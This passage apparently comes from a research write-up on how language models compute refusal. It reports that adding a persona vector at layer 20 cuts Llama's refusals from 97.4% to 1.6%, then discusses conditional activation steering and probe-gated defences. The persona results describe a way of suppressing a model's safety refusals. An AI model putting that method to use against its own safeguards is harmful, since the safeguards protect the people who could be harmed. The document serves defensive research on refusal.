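| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

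Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts on the expression of refusal, after the model has computed the refusal signal. This result follows partly from their design, because they added the persona at layer 20, where it could not affect earlier layers, and removing it at the same layer undid the addition. Adding the persona at layer 8, or creating it with a system prompt, would better test where personas normally act.

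The experiment shows that a change at layer 20 can prevent a refusal the model would otherwise have given, and may cancel the effect of a refusal vector added at layer 14. But fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. With the persona added, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent or only partly revealed harmful content.

### Conditional steering

Steering every request towards refusal would also block harmless ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) addresses this with two vectors. A condition vector tests whether the prompt is of a certain kind, and a behaviour vector produces the refusal. In general form, the change is

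h(m) ← h(m) + g(s(l)) · αv,

where s(l) is a reading at layer l, α sets the strength of the behaviour vector v, and h(m) is the activation at layer m. The gate g is 1 if the reading passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Later methods use finer gates. *GAPS* (2026) describes one called DSAS, which scales the strength of steering by a probe's output. GAPS has a separate gate for each entry of the activation. It steers only the entries that distinguish the unwanted concept from the wanted one, and only when their current values look more like the unwanted concept.

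None of this helps if the reading depends only on the words used. A gate triggered by the word "bleach" would also make the model refuse to pour the lemonade. The gate can follow the referent only if it reads from a layer and token where D is clearly above zero.

Because layers run in order, a reading at layer 24 cannot control a change at layer 8 in the same pass, but it can for the next token. A system could therefore take its reading at a late layer at the end of the prompt, once the model has resolved the referent, and then steer an earlier layer throughout the reply. Kompella and Mahajan's repeated additions suggest that the steering step could work, but they did not make steering depend on such a reading.

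### Choices under each hypothesis

"Tested" in this table means that a study has tried the method on harmful requests or jailbreaks in general. None of these studies used pairs like the bottle requests, so the reasons for preferring a method under a particular hypothesis are inferred.

| Hypothesis | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-first order | Have a separate check combine the facts, since the model's harm signal does not | Escalation to a second classifier tested; use for references inferred |
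| Surface-first order | Steer only when a separate reading of the referent indicates danger | Inferred |
| Referent-first order | Probe the ends of the instruction and template, at layers where D is high | Positions tested for harm and refusal; choice by D inferred |
| Referent-first order | Read a late layer, then steer earlier layers throughout the reply | Repeated steering tested in one model; late gate inferred |
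| Parallel reading | Read many layers, and train on pairs that share their words | Reading many layers tested; benefit for references inferred |
| Parallel reading | Keep word-based and referent-based scores separate, and let only the second control steering | Inferred |
| Any of the three | Average over short windows before taking the maximum in long prompts | Tested for cyberattack requests |
| Any of the three | Read again during the reply | Tested for jailbreaks; benefit for late-resolved references inferred |
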